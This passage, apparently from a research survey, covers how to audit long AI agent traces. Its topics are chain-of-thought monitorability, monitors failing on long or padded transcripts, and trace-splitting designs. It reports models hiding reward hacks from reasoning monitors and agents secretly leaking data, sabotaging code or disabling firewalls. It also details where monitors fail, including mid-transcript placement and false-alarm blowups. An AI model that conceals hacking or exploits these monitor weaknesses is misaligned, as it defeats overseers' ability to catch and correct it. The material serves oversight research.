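Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest can backfire. Cheng quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn the reward without doing the task) that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

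Rewarding only the output is safer than also rewarding the reasoning, but it can still make the reasoning less revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. Second, because the answer depends on the text before it, innocent-looking reasoning can make an acceptable answer more likely, so the training reinforces both. Two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

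Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward something else: how much the reasoning reveals about the answer that follows. For each prompt, the model writes 16 attempts. The added reward for an attempt is, before scaling,

log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all 16 attempts)

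Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average across the 16. The reward is then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the answer doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. Computing this reward requires no monitor and no labels for good and bad reasoning, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

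One experiment trained models on difficult maths problems with a deliberately flawed reward that gave any negative number as much credit as the correct answer. A monitor read the reasoning for signs of cheating. Without the extra training term, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaw and still pass the monitor. On a problem about melting snowballs, it reached one half in its reasoning but answered −50, and the monitor judged the attempt genuine. With the extra term, a model that reached one half in its reasoning also gave that as its answer. This made the model more transparent, but its answer was still wrong, since the correct one was one fifth.

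In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) apply the same idea as a separate stage at the end of training. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, training against a monitor, or further training on synthetic documents. This stage improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

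These results are promising, but the theory behind them covers less than an auditor may want. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy only if it carries information about the output, and that carrying such information isn't enough. An explanation made up after the decision, or an excerpt from the answer, would also carry it. Their proofs also assume that the property under investigation depends only on the prompt and the output, as with code that bypasses its tests. Motives don't fit this assumption, because two agents given the same prompt can submit the same report, one after an honest analysis and the other because it had settled on the conclusion beforehand.

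The auditor may also fail to use information available to it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish an *information gap*, where the monitor wrongly predicts what output the reasoning will lead to, from an *elicitation error*, where the monitor would misjudge the output even if it saw the output. Using the audited model as its own monitor removes the information gap by definition, but brings back the problem of trusting a copy to report on the original.

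### What each record can support

Since written reasoning is becoming less dependable, an auditor can rely more on actions and their results. These are harder for a model to omit, because the software that carries out a command can record it whether or not the model mentions it. But in AISI's tests, recent models evaded action-only monitors more often than earlier models did.

| Record | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
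|---|---|---|
| Complete log of actions and results | The agent never ran a command on the forbidden list | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Written reasoning | The agent had noticed that the file was confidential | Whether it had other reasons that it didn't write down |
| The agent's own summary | The agent still had the user's warning in its context | Whether earlier events happened as described |
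| Final output | The program passes a new set of tests | How the agent arrived at it |

Written reasoning is more useful for showing that an agent did something wrong than for showing that it didn't. If the agent wrote that it chose a statistical test because the others gave results it didn't want, the auditor has strong evidence of bias. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the choice was unbiased, and it becomes weaker as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

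An auditor checking the claim that the agent didn't slant its research may do best to ignore the agent's motive. Suppose the log shows that the agent ran six statistical tests, but the final report mentions only the one with a favourable result. The auditor can establish that the report omitted five tests and have someone repeat the analysis with all six. It doesn't need the agent's reasoning to do this, as long as the agent used tools to run the tests.

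## How much text an auditor reads reliably

A tester can measure how much text an auditor reads reliably by placing the same fault in texts of different lengths and looking for the length at which the auditor's accuracy becomes unacceptable.

Longer inputs make even easy tasks harder for language models. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested models on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and found that performance still fell as the input grew, often unevenly. "Context rot" has since become the usual name for the effect. Auditing is harder than copying because the auditor must work out which of several thousand commands matters.

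### Why ordinary traces give a poor answer

The easiest test is to sort existing traces by length and compare the auditor's accuracy. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes this comparison for existing methods of finding the critical step in a failed agent run. They found it in 35–50% of short traces but in less than 15% of long ones. Some of that drop comes from longer traces having more steps to choose from, not from worse reading. A random guess is right 5% of the time in a trace of 20 steps and 0.5% in one of 200.

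Long traces also tend to come from different kinds of work than short ones. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. A model that read each complete log in a single pass identified the step where the decisive error began in 7.6% of them. The five existing methods tested, including this single-pass reading, scored between 2.8% and 13.2%, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on an older collection whose runs averaged 22 steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two collections cover different tasks and workflows, so the gap does not isolate the effect of length. Two people who annotated the same run chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time, so the right answer is not always clear.

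An auditor can score well on ordinary traces without reading them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) notes that failing runs are usually longer and that annotators usually label the last step as the decisive one. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replaying the run.

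### The same action with 800,000 more tokens

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger avoided these problems by adding harmless text to traces whose faults they already knew. For one test, they attached a malicious action to one command in a clean session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The action either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For a subtler test, they took transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall and joined them to clean sessions.

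The auditors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given a prompt similar to one Anthropic uses for automated monitoring. Each auditor read the whole transcript and answered "true" or "false" when asked whether the agent had done anything harmful. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

The auditors missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as in the original transcripts, because they read the longer text less reliably. How many actions an auditor missed in total also depends on its original miss rate. A thirtyfold rise from 1% to 30% would add about as many misses as a doubling from 30% to 60%.

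All three models now have successors, and Martin and Roger think better training could reduce the problem, so the exact multiples may be out of date. The study still shows that a model with a million-token window may not read a million tokens reliably.

### Position, reminders and repeated checks

The auditors did worst when the bad action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. The detection rate of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. A test that always puts the bad action at the end will overestimate how much text an auditor can read reliably.

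More reasoning usually helped, but models don't always reason more when given a larger token allowance. Opus 4.6 didn't use all the reasoning tokens available to it, and GPT-5.4 did no better with a larger allowance when the harmless text came before the firewall transcript.

Martin and Roger had noticed that models could spot an inserted command if the transcript stopped right after it, so after every tool call they also added a reminder to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped with these obvious commands but not with the firewall attacks when those had 300,000 tokens of harmless text on either side.

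Reminders might help partly because an auditor can lose track of its instructions as well as the evidence. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4-mini audited code under a fixed set of 24 checks. It passed 8 of 10 runs with a context of 10,991 characters but only 3 of 10 with 299,140 characters, or roughly 75,000 tokens. This is weak evidence on its own, because with so few runs a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time even if length had no effect.

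Another remedy is to check the trace repeatedly while the agent is working, so that each action is recent in at least one check. More frequent checks caught more, but if the auditor rereads everything from the start each time, the number of tokens it reads builds up, as it does for an agent that rereads its conversation at every step. In an 800,000-token trace with an action every 5,000 tokens, checking after each of the 160 actions means reading 64.4 million tokens. Checking after every tenth action means reading 6.8 million, still more than eight times the length of the trace.

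Each check can also raise a false alarm. If each of the 160 checks had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the auditor would flag 96% of clean traces at least once. The real figure should be lower, because successive checks cover almost the same text and will often give the same answer.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) gave the least encouraging results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on real transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with one-line attacks inserted. It became much better at finding similar attacks, but its improvement on the firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. Training it to check artificial logs, such as a list of company expenses, against a written policy helped slightly with the inserted attacks but made it worse on the firewall transcripts.

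### What the extra text contains

The number of tokens may matter less than their content. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested this by having a model retrieve the value for a given key, such as the number listed beside a name. The context ranged from 512 to 32,000 tokens, and the added text was either neutral or made up of statements in the same format as the evidence.

For texts of equal length, the loss depended on the content and on how much of the model's attention stayed on the evidence. A single statement that gave the same key a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

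This may help explain the results for coding agents. Martin and Roger's harmless text was real coding activity, full of commands that look much like the malicious one. An auditor might therefore read 200,000 tokens of documentation reliably but struggle with 50,000 tokens of network commands. But looking up a value is much simpler than judging whether a command is harmful, so the finding may not carry over.

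### Why a catch rate alone misleads

An auditor that reads poorly can flag everything instead of missing more. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. Catch rates alone don't reveal this problem, because an auditor that flags every trace has a perfect catch rate.

A measure called *informedness* corrects for this:

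informedness = catch rate − false alarm rate

An auditor that flags every trace has a catch rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1, so its informedness is 0. An auditor that flags nothing or flags traces at random also scores 0, and a perfect auditor scores 1. Balanced accuracy is the same measure rescaled to (1 + informedness)/2.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, used informedness to study judges that approve an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. They took correct plans for an online shop's customer service and replaced one action with a faulty one, such as cancelling another customer's order, exchanging an item for a version the customer hadn't asked for, or changing an address for no reason. The shop's software would have accepted all of these actions, so the judge could not rely on an error message.

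Each faulty plan had a clean version that differed only in that action. The judges reviewed the last 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 planned actions, always ending at the one that differed, which kept the type of error and its position constant. The main judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and Claude Opus 4.8 was among the five other judges.

| Actions reviewed | Llama: catch rate | Llama: false alarm rate | Llama: informedness | Opus 4.8: catch rate | Opus 4.8: false alarm rate | Opus 4.8: informedness |
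|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.985 | 0.032 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.194 | 0.602 | 1.000 | 0.194 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.548 | 0.347 | 1.000 | 0.323 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.806 | 0.108 | 1.000 | 0.742 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

When Llama reviewed eight actions at a time, it rejected 29 of the 31 clean plans, and its informedness had fallen from 0.602 to 0.035. A developer who looked only at the catch rate would still choose that length. Opus 4.8 started with much higher informedness and ended up rejecting everything.

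With only 31 clean plans, small differences in the false alarm rate are unreliable. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 clean plans in AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents write programs that use several apps. Llama's informedness fell there too, from 0.501 for one action to 0.185 for eight. All six judges did best with one or two actions in both settings.

To test whether a higher threshold for rejecting plans would restore the judges' accuracy, Han and colleagues had them estimate the probability of an error in each plan and checked whether faulty plans still ranked above clean ones. In the shop, the ranking became worse with length for all six judges, so a new threshold could not restore their accuracy. In AppWorld, the researchers detected no change in ranking for five of the six, which suggests that those judges had mainly become stricter.

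Informedness does not account for how rare bad traces are. With a catch rate of 0.795 and a false alarm rate of 0.194, an auditor that checks 1,000 traces, one of them bad, will raise about 194 false alarms and have about a one-in-five chance of missing the bad trace. Naagarajan and Streif encountered the same problem with monitors that read an agent's internal states, and they recommend using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first.

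An auditor can also flag a bad trace for the wrong step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks that a user had split into a series of smaller requests. With false alarms limited to 10%, a monitor that read the entire conversation so far flagged 96% of the harmful traces, while one that read only the current message flagged 78%. But even at its best threshold, the monitor that read the entire conversation placed its first flag within the harmful stretch in only 17% of the harmful traces. Most of its other first flags came too early, often on the user's message just before the harm began.

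The same monitor gave high suspicion scores to agents that had refused the harmful request. When it was told to rate only what the agent did, its first flag fell within the harmful stretch in 43% of traces. The wider context helped the monitor detect the misuse, but its instructions also had to specify whose conduct to rate.

### Missing results and longer plans

Much of the fall in Han and colleagues' experiment came from missing information. Suppose a plan looks up a customer's order and then sends a refund to the card used for it. If the judge reviews only the refund, it can compare the card numbers because the lookup has already run. If it reviews both actions together, before either has run, it can't tell which card the order used. When the judge reviews eight actions at once, it may be missing seven earlier results.

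The judges were told that a missing result was not evidence of an error, but their stated reasons for rejection shifted from mismatched details to evidence they couldn't verify. Han and colleagues then gave Llama the results that the earlier actions would have produced. Its false alarm rate for eight actions fell from 0.935 to 0.290 and its informedness rose from 0.035 to 0.490, but two actions remained the best length.

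The number of tokens doesn't explain the original fall. Longer reviews contained fewer tokens in this experiment, because the results of earlier actions take up more space than the planned actions. When Han and colleagues added meaningless padding instead of the results, the false alarm rate for eight actions stayed at 0.968. In AppWorld, however, restoring the available results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

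An auditor reading a finished trace is in a better position because the log contains the results. The auditor could still miss a result if a piece begins just after an important lookup, or if a summary omits it. Asking a model to predict the missing results is not an adequate replacement, since doing so recovered almost none of the loss for eight actions.

The position of the error also mattered here. In a separate test that varied it, Qwen2.5-14B, the smallest judge, caught 24% of errors in the fourth of eight actions and all of those in the last. But it also rejected every clean eight-action plan from the shop, so its perfect score on the last action doesn't show that it can detect errors there.

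### Sessions of 2 to 64 turns

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) varied text length in a task where the auditor sometimes had no evidence to find. A service holds data on several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The auditor must decide whether the answer came from that customer's record or leaked from someone else's. Xu drew the two customers' details at random from the same pool, so a single trace contained no clue about which record the answer came from.

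Xu proves a limit for such cases. Let TV be the total variation distance between clean and leaking traces, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of traces. An auditor that sees one trace then has

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

or, equivalently, an informedness of at most TV. If clean and leaking traces look exactly alike, TV is 0 and no auditor can beat a coin toss. The models' average was accordingly between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. That flat line says nothing good about their reading, because they had no accuracy to lose.

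Xu ran the same request again with different data for the other customer. If the assistant's answer changed, it must have depended on that customer's data. When given both runs and explicitly told to compare the answers, seven models averaged 90.0% on short exchanges and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions.

The models varied widely around the average. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, five of the seven stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, while Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. Both had been nearly perfect on short sessions, so a short test would not have revealed the problem. Current coding agents produce traces much longer than 64 turns, and the other five models could still fail at those lengths.

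Xu also found that models can read even a short text poorly. In another test, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The exchange was two lines long and a 20-line program caught every leak, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. For the seven models that Xu tested with and without an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, the instruction raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The length an auditor can read reliably therefore depends on its instructions as well as the model, and a better prompt may improve a poor result.

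### Errors in long reasoning

A forbidden command or a leaked address appears in one place in a trace, but a flawed argument may depend on an assumption made many pages earlier. In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing, labeled for violations of six principles, including logical correctness, factual consistency and whether the source supports a claim. The best language models they tested as judges struggled to identify subtle errors in long contexts.

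Some of these failures may occur because the auditor lacks the ability to spot the error, not because the text is too long. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight monitors could check 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions. The generating models made the errors themselves; none were inserted for the test. Without the correct answer to compare against, the monitors had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637, which is an informedness of only 0.27. These solutions were already far shorter than a trace of 500,000 tokens, so shortening them would probably not have helped much.

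LRBench includes a judge trained with reinforcement learning that searches over several turns before deciding. It consistently did better than single-turn judges. This agrees with the benefit of repeated checks in Martin and Roger's study, but the improvement could come from the training, the searches or both.

### Different meanings of length

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they lengthened different things.

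| Study | What became longer | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Harmless coding activity around a bad action, up to 800,000 tokens | More misses |
| Han and colleagues | Plans under review, from 1 to 8 actions, without intermediate results | Many more false alarms |
| Xu, with two runs to compare | Sessions, from 2 to 64 turns | Large losses in two of seven models |
| *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* | Neutral or competing text, up to 32,000 tokens | Losses that followed the competing text |

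An auditor that can no longer tell bad traces from clean ones will miss more bad traces if it flags rarely, and raise more false alarms if it flags readily. Martin and Roger tuned their auditors to flag very few clean transcripts, so losing this ability would mainly increase misses. But they did not measure false alarms precisely, so we can't tell from their results how far informedness fell.

Martin and Roger, and also Han and colleagues, found that auditors overlook more in the middle of a text. In three of the four studies, good results on short texts did not carry over to longer ones. None of the studies supports a single reliable reading length for a model. The auditor in the running example might read 200,000 tokens reliably when looking for forbidden commands but only 10,000 when checking an argument. If it has to do both in one reading, each piece can be at most 10,000 tokens long,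 so the developer's 25,000-token pieces would be too long.

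## Splitting a trace and combining the findings

Once the developer knows how much text the auditor reads reliably, it is easy to split the trace into pieces that size, but harder to combine the partial findings (160 in the running example) into one verdict.

The idea of dividing up a thinking task this way is older than agents that work for days. *Factored Cognition* describes a project that the research non-profit Ought began in 2018. The project explored whether people could solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from helpers who don't know the overall problem. Ought's measure of one contribution was what a person can work out in 15 minutes.

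At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model could take in only 2,048 tokens, while the books it trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. It summarised short sections, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one remained. They designed the method for oversight, so that a person who hadn't read the book could rate each summary against the few pages of text it was made from. Most of the designs below are variations on this scheme.

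### Independent pieces

The simplest design gives each piece to a separate copy of the auditor and flags the trace if any copy flags its piece. The copies can all work at once.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the losses from such a design into three factors:

share of the ideal score kept = task factor × combining factor × reader factor

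The task factor is below 1 if the answer depends on connections between pieces and the readers' reports can't convey those connections, however well each reader does. Mistakes in merging the reports lower the combining factor, and mistakes in reading the pieces lower the reader factor. If the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the design keeps about 65% of the ideal score. Better readers would raise only the reader factor.

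Tests of the design used models from 2024 and inputs of 128,000 tokens, cut into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. One task was to find a particular number in a long list, such as the second smallest. When the models read the whole list, GPT-4o was right 33% of the time and the weaker GPT-4o mini 11%. With the list in pieces of 4,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini was right 55% of the time, so a weaker model that reads in pieces can beat a stronger one that reads everything at once.

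Splitting did not help when the models had to name a masked character in a film or play script, a task that depends on how the characters talk to each other throughout the script. Llama 3.1 70B got 18% right with the whole script, 17% with pieces of 64,000 tokens and 4% with pieces of 1,000 tokens. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference. Overlap can only help when related passages are close together on either side of a cut, so it would not connect the appearances of the confidential spreadsheet in pieces 12 and 140 of the running example.

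The instructions to the readers matter too. If each reader returns only the second smallest number in its own piece, nobody can work out the second smallest overall, so each has to return its two smallest. Xu and colleagues had another model rewrite the instructions in this way, which clearly improved the results. Similarly, if an audit asks whether the agent made more than 500 paid requests, all 160 readers could truthfully answer "no" about their own pieces while the total is 900, so each reader should report its count instead.

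The best piece size varied with the model and the task, but was mostly between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Testing each size on five documents was usually enough to find the best size or one that scored nearly as well. A developer could choose a piece size the same way, using a few traces whose faults are already known.

### How false alarms add up

The auditor gets 160 chances to raise a false alarm about a clean trace. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean pieces, and its errors are independent, the share of clean traces with at least one flag is

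1 − 0.99^160 ≈ 80%

To keep false alarms at 1% per trace, the auditor can wrongly flag only about 0.006% of clean pieces, or one in 16,000. Such a low rate is hard to confirm. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester who sees no false alarms in n trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Confirming 0.006% therefore takes about 48,000 clean pieces with no false alarms, or 300 clean traces of this length. Errors in pieces of the same trace are probably correlated, which would lower the 80%, but this effect should be measured before anyone relies on it.

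A stricter threshold for flagging a piece reduces false alarms but also misses more bad pieces. The developer can instead require several flagged pieces before flagging the trace. If each piece has a 1% false alarm rate, requiring six flagged pieces lowers the trace's false alarm rate to about 0.6%. This works for checking whether carelessness was widespread, but it would miss an agent that leaked one file in one piece.

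Having a better auditor or a person reread the flagged pieces is more promising. A clean trace has 1.6 flagged pieces on average, so rereading them takes only about 40,000 tokens. But the second reader must clear more than 99% of the wrongly flagged pieces to reduce the share of clean traces that end up flagged to 1%. If it clears nine in ten, about 15% of clean traces are still flagged.

### A running summary

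To connect distant pieces, the auditor can read them in order and carry notes forward. Each reading includes a 25,000-token piece and up to 20,000 tokens of notes, which fits within the auditor's reliable reading length of 50,000 tokens. The auditor reads about 7.2 million tokens in total. It can't read the pieces in parallel, because each reading needs the notes from the one before. If a reading takes a minute, the audit takes two hours and 40 minutes, compared with one minute for parallel reading.

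When the auditor reaches piece 140 and sees the agent attach a spreadsheet to an email, it can recognize the breach if its notes still contain the user's warning from piece 12. But if the auditor revises its notes after every piece, it may lose the warning along the way. If each revision has a 99% chance of keeping the warning, the chance that it remains after 128 revisions is only 28%. To raise that to 90%, each revision would need a more than 99.9% chance of keeping it.

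The developer can avoid most of this loss by keeping the facts that the claim depends on in a list that the auditor can add to but not rewrite. The auditor adds each confidential file it finds, and an ordinary program stores the list and shows it to the auditor with every later piece of the trace. A file can then go missing only if the auditor overlooks it on first reading. This works if the developer knows beforehand what belongs on the list.

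### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues' method combines the pieces as a tree. In the running example, 2,000-token summaries of the 160 pieces total 320,000 tokens. That exceeds the auditor's 200,000-token window, let alone its reliable reading length, so the tree needs a second level. The summaries form eight batches of 20, and the auditor condenses each batch from 40,000 tokens to 5,000. The final judge then reads the resulting 40,000 tokens. The extra levels add only 360,000 tokens of reading to the first pass's 4 million.

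Each detail goes through two rounds of summarising before it reaches the final judge, wherever it appears in the trace. If each round keeps a detail 90% of the time, it reaches the judge 81% of the time. Detecting the spreadsheet breach requires two details, the warning and the email. If the survival of one is independent of the other, both reach the judge only 66% of the time, and the judge still has to connect them.

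These percentages are assumptions, and the true figure for an inconspicuous detail may be much worse. Wu and colleagues warned that a theme could disappear if it was spread over many chapters in hints too minor for a chapter summary. Their model also misread passages because it lacked context. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for a character's hand for a dance, the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. Errors in lower-level summaries accumulated at higher levels, and raters scored whole-book summaries well below summaries of individual sections.

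The intermediate summaries remain useful after the final one exists. When Wu and colleagues gave a separate model questions about a book, it answered better from the summaries one level down than from the final summary. An auditor with a specific question should likewise go back down the tree, and to the original text if necessary.

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tree with a running summary. GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens, in both ways, and annotators marked every passage they found confusing. They marked 840 in the running summaries and 353 in those from the tree, but sometimes preferred the running summaries because they were more detailed. The annotators never compared the summaries with the books, so the counts measure coherence and not accuracy. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because a coherent summary can still omit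 a crucial command.

Anthropic has used summaries of summaries to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a first level that reduces each interaction, sometimes hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. A second level combines these summaries, usually all those from one user, into a report on the pattern of use. This can reveal a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks like ordinary website testing but thousands of them amount to fraud.

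Staff compared the first-level summaries with the originals. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, though both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. The second-level reports were harder to check because they draw broader inferences, so they cite the interactions they rely on. Reviewers read those interactions along with a random sample of others. The citations help reviewers dismiss false alarms, and the random sample gives them their only chance of finding what the summaries left out.

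### Combining the tree with a running summary

In a plain tree, the model reading piece 140 is given nothing from piece 12. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the model earlier summaries from the same level along with each new section. But in the running example, at most a dozen 2,000-token summaries fit beside a 25,000-token piece, so the warning would drop out of the model's context long before piece 140. The audit would still need a separate list of confidential files.

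*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that combines hierarchical and sequential reading on agents that secretly misbehaved, for example by leaking data. Some of the agents used software tools and others operated a computer. The hybrid monitor consistently beat the standard designs and allowed weaker models to oversee stronger agents. Sending people only the cases it had flagged raised the catch rate by 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Agents that knew about the monitoring were substantially harder to catch, and giving the monitor more information about what to look for helped less than Kale and colleagues had expected.

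### A ledger of facts

A summariser decides what is important while it reads, before it knows how the facts fit together. *Paranoid Monitors* separates recording from judging. First, a model with neutral instructions parses the log and records relevant events in a structured ledger. Another model then reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

The test used an agent that was supposed to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed her friends and pay them. The researchers lengthened the traces with harmless searches and introduced four kinds of violation:

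- paying an address that differed slightly from the one the user gave
- paying the wrong person for a role such as logistics lead
- exceeding a limit through several payments that were each below it
- spending from a budget that the user had ruled out

The researchers placed each violation at the beginning, middle or end of traces in six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, with 20 traces for each combination. Every bad trace had a clean counterpart. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the bad traces minus that of the clean ones.

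When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole trace as an ordinary monitor, its gap fell to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. With the ledger, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the violations. All seven Claude models tested got better at noticing the forbidden budget, but the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder violations. The neutral instructions also prevented refusals. Without them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess any of the split payments in traces of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. But the neutral wording sometimes made the judge miss the pattern and score split payments too low.

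The comparison probably overstates the ledger's advantage. Its first stage had specific instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing in advance what to look for, which would help any design.

The first stage also read the entire trace, so a longer trace needs a ledger built piece by piece. In the running example, the judge can read all 160 partial ledgers reliably only if each is at most about 300 tokens. Unlike summaries, ledgers have entries in a fixed format, so a program can add up the payments from all 160 pieces exactly, and the judge needs only the totals and the payments that break a rule.

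### Extracting the evidence

A model can also select passages from the trace without rewriting them. In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, an extractor reads the trace and picks out the steps that most need review. An evaluator then scores the trace using the user's task and the original text of those steps. This preserves all the detail in the selected steps, but the evaluator doesn't receive anything the extractor passed over.

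In its first tests, on traces of 1,000 to 40,000 tokens, the design worked best on short programming tasks that an agent had sabotaged. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, it caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next best method at a false alarm rate of 1%. This may be partly because the evaluator sees fewer of the agent's explanations, which had often persuaded monitors that the user wanted the sabotage. The design did less well on the longer traces of an office assistant, because the extractor sometimes accepted such explanations and left out the most suspicious passages.

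*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction with six inexpensive auditors on 1,037 traces in which Claude Opus 4.6 did system administration and also carried out a hidden harmful task, and on 620 clean traces. The extractor always picked at least ten steps. In the running example, ten steps from each of the 160 pieces would make 1,600 steps, or 800,000 tokens at 500 tokens each. An extractor that works piece by piece therefore needs either the option to return nothing or a second round of selection.

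### Links between distant steps

Ben-Levi and colleagues' main contribution is a set of hints that ordinary programs add to the trace before any model judges it. First, a program divides the trace into numbered steps, each with one tool call and its result. It then parses each command to record what the step did, such as writing a file, running a program or contacting a server. Finally, it links two steps if one depends on the other through something they share. If the agent writes a file in step 300 and runs it in step 4,100, the auditor sees a note at both steps about the connection.

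Such links could restore some of the connections that splitting cuts. An ordinary program has no context window, so it can index all 4 million tokens. In the running example, it would find that steps in pieces 12 and 140 refer to the same spreadsheet, and the auditor could read just those two steps side by side. If the program found 500 pairs like this, with 1,000 tokens per step, the auditor would read a million tokens, compared with 636 million for reading every pair of pieces.

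If 1,000 steps touch the same log file, they form 499,500 pairs, so it makes sense to link two steps only when one uses what the other produced. Linking also depends on recognizable names, so it misses the same connections as a program that compares lists of files.

The other hints come from standard security scanners and from a list of what the user's task permits. A model writes the list from the task alone, and a program compares the agent's actions with it. For the 974 bad traces with a labeled harmful step, the table gives the share in which the extractor picked out that step.

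| Auditor | Harmful step extracted, no hints | Harmful step extracted, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.3% | 97.2% |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the hints raised the catch rate for five of the six auditors, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest and up to 8 for the stronger ones. They increased the number of tokens the auditors read by only 16% to 19%. Even Qwen3.6-Flash, which did particularly well, caught only 51.8% of the bad traces, although its extractor had found the harmful step in almost all of them. Most of the remaining misses occurred because the evaluator accepted a harmless explanation or gave too low a score. Using shorter pieces would not fix these misses, because they result from the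 evaluator's limited ability.

A better evaluator helped much more than a better extractor. In a smaller test with 200 bad and 200 clean traces, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini as the evaluator closed 91% of the gap between using the weaker model for both stages and using the stronger one for both. Replacing only the extractor closed none of it. A developer could therefore use a cheap model to read the trace and a better one to judge the extracts. At the list prices given earlier, having Claude Haiku 5.5 read the whole trace and Claude Fable 5.2 read 40,000 tokens of extracts would cost as little as $0.72, compared with $32 for Fable alone.

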